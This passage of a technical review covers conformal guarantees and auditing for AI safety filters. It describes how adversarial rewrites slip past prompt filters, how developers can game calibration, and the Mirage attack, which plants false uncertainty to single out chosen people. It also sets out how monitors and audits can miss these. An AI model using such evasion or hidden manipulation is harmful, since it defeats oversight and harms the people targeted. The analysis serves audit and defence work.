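| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

For the ordinary model, coverage stayed within two points of the target at test strengths from 4 to 10. Calibrating at strength 16 shifted this range to 13–18. The developer can therefore choose which attack strengths to prepare for, but calibrating with a stronger attack doesn't widen the range much, if at all. The ordinary model's sets also contained about eight of the ten labels, so they gave users very little information.

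Training on attacked images made the sets much smaller. But when the training attacks were strong, coverage fell to about 70% against the weakest test attacks, a drop that Qian and Xing's theory doesn't predict. This may be because the models learned to recognise traces of the training attack, which are fainter in weaker attacks.

Qian and Xing used the same simple one-step attack for training, calibration and testing. A more thorough adversary could find worse changes of the same size, and nothing in their method limits the damage. Smoothing's guarantee covers every change within its radius, but only for the type of distance used in its proof. In preliminary trials, Qian and Xing found that the 2022 smoothing method also lost coverage against their attack at strength 8. On a 32-by-32 colour image, such an attack can move the input by 1.74, about 14 times the radius of 0.125 in the earlier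 example.

### Cheaper certificates

A robustness certificate is a check that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. Smoothing can provide one, but it runs the model about 2,000 times per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a check that needs less computation but is sometimes wrong, and uses conformal risk control to limit how often it is wrong.

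The developer first runs the slow certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. The fast check adds noise to an image once and approves the model's answer if its confidence is above a threshold. A false approval happens when an attack changes the answer and the check still approves it. Images that pass the slow certificate cannot produce false approvals, so the developer sets the threshold to make approvals rare among those that fail.

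To keep false approvals at 5% under attack, the developer must aim for a lower rate on clean images. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives this rate as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/0.5). The first column of percentages below comes from that formula, and the others from tests on ImageNet.

| Radius r | Rate to aim for on clean images | Certified by the expensive method | Approved by the cheap check | Measured false approvals |
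|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none reported | none reported |

The largest radius probably fails because there are too few calibration images. The conformal rule counts one extra false approval for the unseen case, so a target of 0.08% requires about 1,200 images, but the experiments used between 200 and 500.

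At the smallest radius, the faster check needs one run of the model instead of 1,950. Choosing the label takes another 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. A developer can also use the slower certificate whenever the faster check does not approve an image. That raised the share of approved images to 72.4% but took 829 runs on average.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, so at the smallest radius, where the check approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume that the adversary doesn't control which clean images arrive. Someone who can choose the original image can look for one that the check gets wrong, just as an adversary can choose a prompt from the tenth of prompts that a robust filter may miss.

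### Why rewritten prompts don't fit

The same work tests a text model that sorts news articles into four topics, against an adversary who can insert a few tokens. With one inserted token, the slower method certified 89.3% of articles and the faster check approved 70.7%. With five, the figures fell to 14.6% and 4.5%. Someone rewording a harmful request can easily change more than five words.

A perturbation ball suits images because a small change to the pixels almost never changes what a picture shows. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Suppose a harmful prompt has 20 words and the ball allows an adversary to replace all of them. The ball then contains every 20-word prompt, including the most harmless, so the worst score in the ball is the lowest score of any 20-word prompt. A filter calibrated on worst scores would have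 to block practically every prompt of that length. A smaller ball avoids this but leaves out most rewrites.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes a different defence, for software that detects attacks on computer networks. The developer calculates the score from features that the permitted changes can't affect, instead of bounding how far an adversary can move the score. The score then stays the same under attack, so the threshold needs no extra margin. This works when the developer knows what an adversary can change. But people who send prompts control every word, so a prompt filter would need a score that depends only on meaning, and no one knows how to guarantee that.

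An adversary can substantially reduce a classifier's accuracy by rewriting prompts. The small classifier in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, described earlier, had an accuracy of 0.785 on plain prompts but 0.591 on adversarial rewrites.

A developer could collect new prompts after an attack begins and reweight the old calibration set to resemble them. Developers usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that this method failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers tested. The second classifier separated old from new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the safety classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers raised coverage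 by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. Leong measured this improvement only for shifts in the prompts over time.

### Recalibrating after every case

Online methods make no assumption about how future cases resemble past ones. They adjust the threshold as errors occur. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the developer keeps a working error level, a, and uses it in place of alpha to find the threshold. After each case, the system updates it:

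new a = a + step size × (alpha − error)

The error is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the filter has an alpha of 10% and a step size of 0.01, and updates only on harmful prompts, each catch raises a by 0.001, which makes the filter slightly more lenient. Each miss lowers a by 0.009, which cancels out nine catches.

Adding up all the updates over T cases shows why the average error approaches the target:

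average error − alpha = (first a − last a) / (step size × T)

The working level can't drift far. Below 0 the filter blocks everything, so it makes no misses and a rises. Above 1 it lets everything through, so every harmful prompt is a miss and a falls. This gives the long-run bound:

|average error − alpha| ≤ (max(first a, 1 − first a) + step size) / (step size × T)

If a starts at 0.1, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 harmful prompts and within 1.4 points after 6,404. The bound holds for any sequence of prompts, even one from an adversary who watches the filter and reacts.

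A coverage guarantee can hold on any data partly because it requires very little. A system could output the set of all labels nine times, then an empty set, and repeat. Its coverage would be exactly 90% on any data, but none of its sets would be useful.

An adversary can make the real method behave the same way. Suppose every harmful prompt now scores below all 1,000 calibration prompts. The filter can catch these prompts only by blocking everything, which it does whenever a is below 1/1001. After each miss, it blocks everything until it has caught nine more harmful prompts. By then a has risen enough to let the next one through. The miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but the filter no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

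The method also requires feedback after each case on whether the system was right. A filter's operator rarely gets this feedback, because nobody labels most of the prompts that get through.

### Asking for a few labels

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* describes a method that needs far fewer labels. For each prompt, the system either outputs a prediction set or asks a person or a stronger model for the correct label. It never learns whether the sets it outputs were right. The method works as follows:

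1. Fix a list of possible thresholds between 0 and 1. A threshold m gives a set with every label whose probability is within m of the most likely label's, so m = 1 includes all labels.
2. For each prompt, ask for the label with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of prompts. For 6,404 prompts this is 5.4%, or about 345 questions.
3. When the label arrives, calculate the reward that each threshold would have earned. A set without the correct label earns 0, and a set with it earns 1 − m × (1 − β), where β is a target parameter the developer chooses.
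4. For every other prompt, pick a threshold at random, favouring those with the highest estimated total reward, and output its set.

The labels come from randomly chosen prompts, so the system can estimate how every threshold would have done on the whole stream, including thresholds it has never used.

With β = 0.75, including every label always earns 0.75, so the best single threshold earns at least that on average. The researchers prove a limit on how far the method's average reward can fall below that of the best threshold. A set earns at most 1 if it contains the correct label and nothing otherwise, so coverage is at least as high as the average reward. With M thresholds on the list, this gives:

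expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(log M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

For 64 thresholds and the 6,404 adversarial prompts, the bound is:

0.75 − (2 × 2.04 + 1) / 18.6 ≈ 0.48

Measured coverage was 0.72, and the sets contained an average of 2.99 of the 14 labels. Every request for a label counts as a failure in this measure, so coverage among the sets the system output was about 0.76. With only eight thresholds, overall coverage was 0.78, but the sets contained 5.75 labels on average.

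The proof guarantees much less coverage than was measured. With 64 thresholds and this many prompts, it guarantees at most 0.73, even at β = 1, where the reward no longer favours small sets. Bringing the guarantee within five points of β would take about a million prompts. The 0.48 is also an average over the method's random choices. The paper's second bound holds for a single run with a chosen probability, but at 95% confidence it falls below zero here.

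Adaptive conformal inference, which received the correct label after every prediction, produced smaller sets than the researchers' method at similar coverage, but the difference was modest considering that it used about 20 times as many labels.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance. The adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but can't react to anything the system does. The experiment was an even easier test, because the researchers shuffled the prompts and took the rewrites from an existing dataset. A real adversary can see whether a prompt got through before choosing the next one, a case the researchers leave to future work.

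## What can an auditor detect?

Rules about data only constrain a developer if someone can detect violations. What an auditor can detect depends on what the developer shares, and on whether the auditor can collect data independently or monitor the filter after release.

### The threshold, the calibration data and the log

An auditor can learn almost nothing from the threshold alone. Whether a cut-off of 0.37 is strict or lenient depends on how harmful prompts score. Even if the auditor knows those scores, a single honest calibration can, by luck, produce the same threshold as running 20 calibrations and keeping the highest result.

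If the developer hands over the 1,000 calibration prompts, their labels and the scoring model, the auditor can rerun the model and check that the threshold is the 100th smallest score. This catches arithmetic errors, thresholds taken from the wrong rank and scores left over from an older version of the model. The auditor can also search the prompts for near-copies, in case the 1,000 prompts are 20 variants each of 50 templates.

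The auditor can also check the labels if the developer kept the prompts that the reviewer called harmless. Suppose a lenient reviewer rejected 5,000 prompts as harmless, but 250 of them were harmful. A random sample of 100 rejected prompts would include at least one of the harmful ones with probability 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). Without the rejected prompts, the auditor would find no labeling errors, because every prompt in the calibration set is harmful.

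An auditor can't learn from the calibration data which prompts the developer never collected, which earlier draws it threw away or which other configurations did worse. Dilution is also hard to prove. If half the prompts are blatant, the auditor will see a cluster of very high scores, but has to know what users send before calling it suspicious.

A complete log of attempts fills some of these gaps, because it shows how many calibrations and configurations to correct for. An auditor can also use it as evidence against a developer's explanation. Suppose the log shows 20 calibrations of the same score, and the developer says that the choice among them didn't depend on the thresholds. If that is true, the deployed threshold has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. The chance of deploying the highest in three releases in a row, with 20 calibrations each, is 1 in 8,000. But the auditor can't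 see practice runs on a private copy of the data, and even a perfect log doesn't rule out a calibration set from the wrong population.

### Testing on fresh prompts

An auditor can measure the miss rate directly by collecting new harmful prompts. If these prompts come from the population the filter faces and the auditor's reviewers are strict enough, omitted kinds of prompt, dilution, lenient labels and selection among thresholds will all raise the measured rate. The test doesn't show which of them raised it.

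Take the developer who keeps the highest of 20 thresholds, with an average miss rate of 11.8% instead of the promised 10%. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of flagging a filter that misses exactly 10%, and an 80% chance of flagging one that misses 11.8%. If p₀ is the promised rate and p₁ the true one, the number of harmful prompts needed is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

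A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. The formula gives about 1,800 prompts, and the auditor flags the filter if 202 or more of them get through.

| Promised miss rate | True miss rate | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 10% | 15% | 250 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 5,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 22,600 |
| 1% | 1.18% | 20,000 |
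| 0.1% | 0.118% | 202,000 |

Halving the gap between the actual and promised miss rates roughly quadruples the number of prompts an auditor needs. If the promised rate is ten times lower and the developer exceeds it by the same proportion, the auditor needs about ten times as many prompts, because misses are rarer and each prompt provides less information. An auditor can therefore find gross failures with relatively few prompts, but needs a very large number to catch a developer who cheats slightly on a strict promise.

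Stopping early when the answer is clear saves some prompts. But *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies a classical lower bound to safety assessments, and this bound also grows as one over the gap squared. For the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate, it implies that any test to distinguish 10% from 11.8% needs at least 820 harmful prompts on average when the filter meets its guarantee.

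The auditor also has to find the harmful prompts. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, finding 1,800 of them by random sampling means labeling about 180,000 prompts. Using another classifier to pick out likely candidates would reduce the labeling, but it would leave out subtle harmful prompts that both classifiers overlook.

A developer who promised only the marginal guarantee could object to the test. Nearly half of honest thresholds have a true miss rate above 10%, so the test with 1,800 prompts would flag about 15% of honest developers. If the auditor raised the limit to allow for unlucky calibration draws, many selected thresholds would pass. An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking for the high-probability guarantee from the start, because it covers the deployed threshold itself.

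Even a large fresh sample will miss some failures. A sample of 1,800 harmful prompts will probably contain no examples of a kind that makes up one in 10,000. To detect failures that affect only one group, the auditor must test that group separately. If the auditor tests 20 kinds of harm separately and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each kind needs about 3,800 harmful prompts, or about 77,000 altogether.

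### Artificial uncertainty about chosen people

An auditor who only counts misses can't detect a system that harms people by abstaining. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model reports low confidence about them, and a rule that looks like ordinary caution sends them into a long and demanding review. In conformal terms, the model gives these applicants a prediction set containing both "will repay" and "won't repay". That set always contains the right answer, so it never counts as a miss, and coverage looks excellent.

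Their attack, called Mirage, retrains an existing model in two ways at once. For most inputs the training is normal. For inputs in a chosen region, it pushes the model towards nearly equal probabilities for all labels, with a small bonus b for the correct one. With C labels, the target for the correct label is:

b + (1 − b)/C

For a loan model with two labels and b = 0.2, that confidence is 60%. The model still picks the right label, so auditing its accuracy would not reveal the manipulation, but a rule that abstains below 70% confidence now abstains on almost everyone in the region. Rabanser and colleagues also prove that someone can change the confidence of any ordinary feed-forward network inside a chosen box of inputs, and nowhere else, by adding neurons. Proof that a network computed its outputs correctly therefore doesn't rule out false uncertainty, which can be built into the network.

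The attack leaves a trace in the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 60% confident, it is right about 60% of the time. On the targeted loan applicants, the model attacked with Mirage is right about 94% of the time, but its confidence is only 60%. To find such gaps, the auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

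A lender won't want to give an auditor its model, and an auditor can't trust confidence values that the lender types into a spreadsheet. Confidential Guardian solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The audit has four steps:

1. The lender commits to its model, so that it can't swap in another one later.
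2. For each case in the auditor's reference set, the lender proves that the committed model produced the prediction, which itself stays hidden.
3. The lender proves that it put every prediction in the right bin and added up the confidences and correct answers properly.
4. The protocol reveals only whether the gap in every bin is below a public tolerance.

The auditor learns nothing else about the model's weights or training data. The lender can't fake the result, but it could still use a different model on real customers. To rule that out, it has to prove that each customer's prediction came from the model it committed to. The lender should also commit to the model before it sees the reference set, or it could train the model to behave well on those cases.

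Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack and the audit on five tasks. The calibration errors below are in percentage points, and the proof times for the two image tasks are estimates.

| Task | Targeted region | Share of cases | Accuracy before / after attack | Average calibration error before / after | Gap in targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | A rectangle | 5.3% | 97.6% / 97.6% | 3.3 / 9.1 | 37.2 | 0.03 s |
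| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7% / 91.8% | 0.9 / 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 s |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% / 84.9% | 1.1 / 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 s |
| Objects in photographs | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% / 83.9% | 6.6 / 18.2 | 58.5 | under 333 s |
| Age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% / 57.0% | 6.7 / 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 s |

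Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration became clearly worse, with the average calibration error rising by nearly 12 points. Willows make up 1% of the photographs, and changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise that average by at most two points, so the retraining must have changed the model's confidence in other images as well. A more careful attacker could probably raise the average much less.

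The tolerance is also hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues give one to three percentage points of average error as an example. At three points, the attacked loan and income models would both pass, while the two honest image models would fail. Checking each bin separately works better, because the targeted bins were off by 11.4 and 9.2 points. But small bins are noisy. With 20 people in a bin and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, so an honest lender could fail by chance. Models are also often miscalibrated by accident, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

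A lender can make the attack harder to detect by using a larger bonus. With b = 0.8, the loan model's target confidence rises to 90% and the gap in the targeted bin shrinks to 4.2 points. But the targeted applicants' confidence then overlaps much more with everyone else's, so the lender can no longer single them out with a threshold.

The audit works only if the reference set includes enough of the people the lender has targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people from the set, the attack became steadily harder to detect. With none left, the model was only slightly underconfident on the remaining data, probably because training had also lowered its confidence in predictions for similar people. An auditor who doesn't know whom a lender might want to avoid therefore needs a broad sample. A lender that supplies its own reference set can leave out the people it targeted.

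Computing time limits the method to small models for now. At the measured speed, proving all 9,000 reference cases for the loan model takes about an hour on a laptop. Proving the 4,741 faces for the face model would take 18 days and require about six terabytes of communication, and language models are far larger.

### Checking again after release

All the audits so far happen at one moment. Singh proves that a certificate nobody revisits can't bound the harm from someone who acts only after the auditor issues it. An auditor who keeps watching can also notice users adapting to the threshold or new kinds of prompt arriving.

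An auditor who repeats an ordinary test every week adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link this kind of peeking at results to science's recent reproducibility crisis. But if the auditor waits for a fixed date, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the full year can look fine.

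The running e-value described earlier lets the auditor check the result after every prompt. To detect an unsafe filter rather than approve a safe one, the auditor starts at 1, multiplies by 1.18 (0.118/0.10) for each harmful prompt the filter misses and by 0.98 (0.882/0.90) for each one it catches, and raises an alarm at 20. If the filter's true miss rate never exceeds 10%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The auditor doesn't have to guess the miss rate beforehand, and the alarm takes an average of about 1,750 harmful prompts if the filter misses 11.8% of them, 390 if it misses 15%, and 180 if it misses 20%.

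*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a more general test that works for any loss between 0 and 1. The test uses a labelled holdout to calculate an upper limit on the system's error rate before release. It also calculates a lower limit on the average error rate since release, which stays valid however often someone recalculates it. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the auditor chose in advance. An auditor can also replace the upper limit and tolerance with a fixed ceiling, such as 10%.

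The tolerance keeps the test from raising an alarm when the data change harmlessly. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog to the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and monitored the coverage of prediction sets, treating a fall of five percentage points as serious. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method and finds that it, too, detects larger rises in errors sooner on average.

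A long period of good performance can hide a recent failure, because the test uses the average since release. Suppose a filter misses 8% of its first 10,000 harmful prompts and 20% from then on. The running average doesn't reach 12% until another 5,000 harmful prompts have arrived. The auditor can fix this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This detects failures faster, but a false alarm will probably come eventually. The auditor can only control the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1/delta cases, or 10,000 if delta is 0.0001.

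These tests need true labels, although the labels can arrive late or in batches. For a safety filter, reviewers must see a random sample of all traffic, including prompts that the filter let through. If the operator chooses which prompts to label, the auditor again relies on the developer's choice of data.

### Stretching a small number of labels

An AI judge can label far more cases than people can, but its mistakes may be systematic. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

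error rate = judge's rate on cases without human labels + (human rate − judge's rate) on cases with human labels

A lenient judge's rate is too low in both groups, and the correction cancels the error on average. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the same kind of test as Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes the estimate noisier, and the method can use earlier batches to reduce the judge's weight.

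Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of cases, and the auditor has 200 human labels and 10,000 from a judge. An estimate of the error rate from the human labels alone has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If the judge agrees with people in 98% of cases, adding the judge's labels reduces this to about 1.0 point, as good as four times as many human labels. With 95% agreement, it is 1.6 points. Some monitors use no human labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that they need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check.

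### Reweighting the calibration set

If monitoring shows that the population has changed, the developer may not need a new calibration set. Reweighting, described earlier, gives each prompt a weight that reflects how much more or less common its type has become. The p-value of a new prompt is then:

(weight of calibration prompts scoring at or below it + its own weight) / (weight of all calibration prompts + its own weight)

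As before, the filter lets the prompt through if this is at most 10%. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

In the earlier example, each disguised prompt has a weight of 10 and every other prompt about 0.91. With ten disguised prompts in the calibration set, the total weight is 1,000. A new disguised prompt gets through only if the calibration prompts at or below its score weigh at most 91 in total. If five disguised calibration prompts have very low scores, they account for 50 of that 91. A standard measure of the information left is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 550, so the 1,000 weighted prompts carry about as much information as 550 unweighted ones.

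The method assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer for each input has not. The developer must also estimate the weights, usually with a second classifier that tells new prompts from old ones. If it gives an old prompt a probability q of being new, the prompt's weight is proportional to q/(1 − q).

Reweighting gave every calibration prompt the same weight for three of the four safety classifiers that Leong tested. The effective sample size was therefore the full 300, which looks healthy but means that the weights had no effect. For the fourth classifier, coverage of paraphrased prompts had fallen to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%, still short of the 90% target. The test was hard for the method because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the mix of labels had changed along with the inputs.

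### Telling harmless changes from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with continuous monitoring. For each new labelled case, the system calculates a conformal p-value from how badly the model's prediction fits the true label. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system tests this with a running score. To detect an excess of small p-values, for example, it multiplies the score by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, but a run of bad predictions makes the score grow. If the alarm is set at 100 times the starting score, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

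A monitor that doesn't reweight its calibration data reacts to any change, even a welcome one. In a test on medical spending data, a shift in the mix of patients increased coverage, but the ordinary monitor still raised an alarm. WATCH, which reweighted the calibration data, raised no alarm and gave narrower intervals with the same coverage.

A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps explain an alarm. If only the input monitor reacts, the population has changed in a way that reweighting can handle. If both react, the change is too extreme to correct. If only the main monitor reacts, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. An alarm can also mean the estimated weights are wrong, since the 1% limit depends on correct weights.

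Prinster and colleagues compared their monitor with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test after the right answers changed, allowing each a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| Data | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the other test, but it tests for any change in how well predictions fit, while the slower test checks whether coverage has become worse. An auditor who has to show that a developer broke a 10% promise needs the slower test. Both tests used the true label of every case.

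### Watching scores without labels

An auditor can monitor the filter without labels by comparing its recent scores with older ones. Leong tested a common version, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores and that of an earlier reference sample. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit set from simulated streams with no change.

Each of Leong's 800 test streams began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests in a mixture of languages. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts, ranging from 24 to 94 across combinations of classifier and change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so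 the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms.

The switch was easy to detect because the prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful, and a classifier that works well scores the two very differently. The experiment measures how fast the monitor detects a change in the scores, but gives little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

The monitor also raises more false alarms when harmless prompts are more varied. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

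The failure that matters most for a safety filter barely changes the overall distribution of scores. Suppose harmful prompts make up 1% of traffic, and users learn to reword them until the filter misses 50% of them instead of 10%. Only 0.4% of all scores move from above the threshold to below it. An auditor comparing score distributions would need more than 100,000 prompts to detect a change that small, and by then about 500 harmful prompts would have got through.
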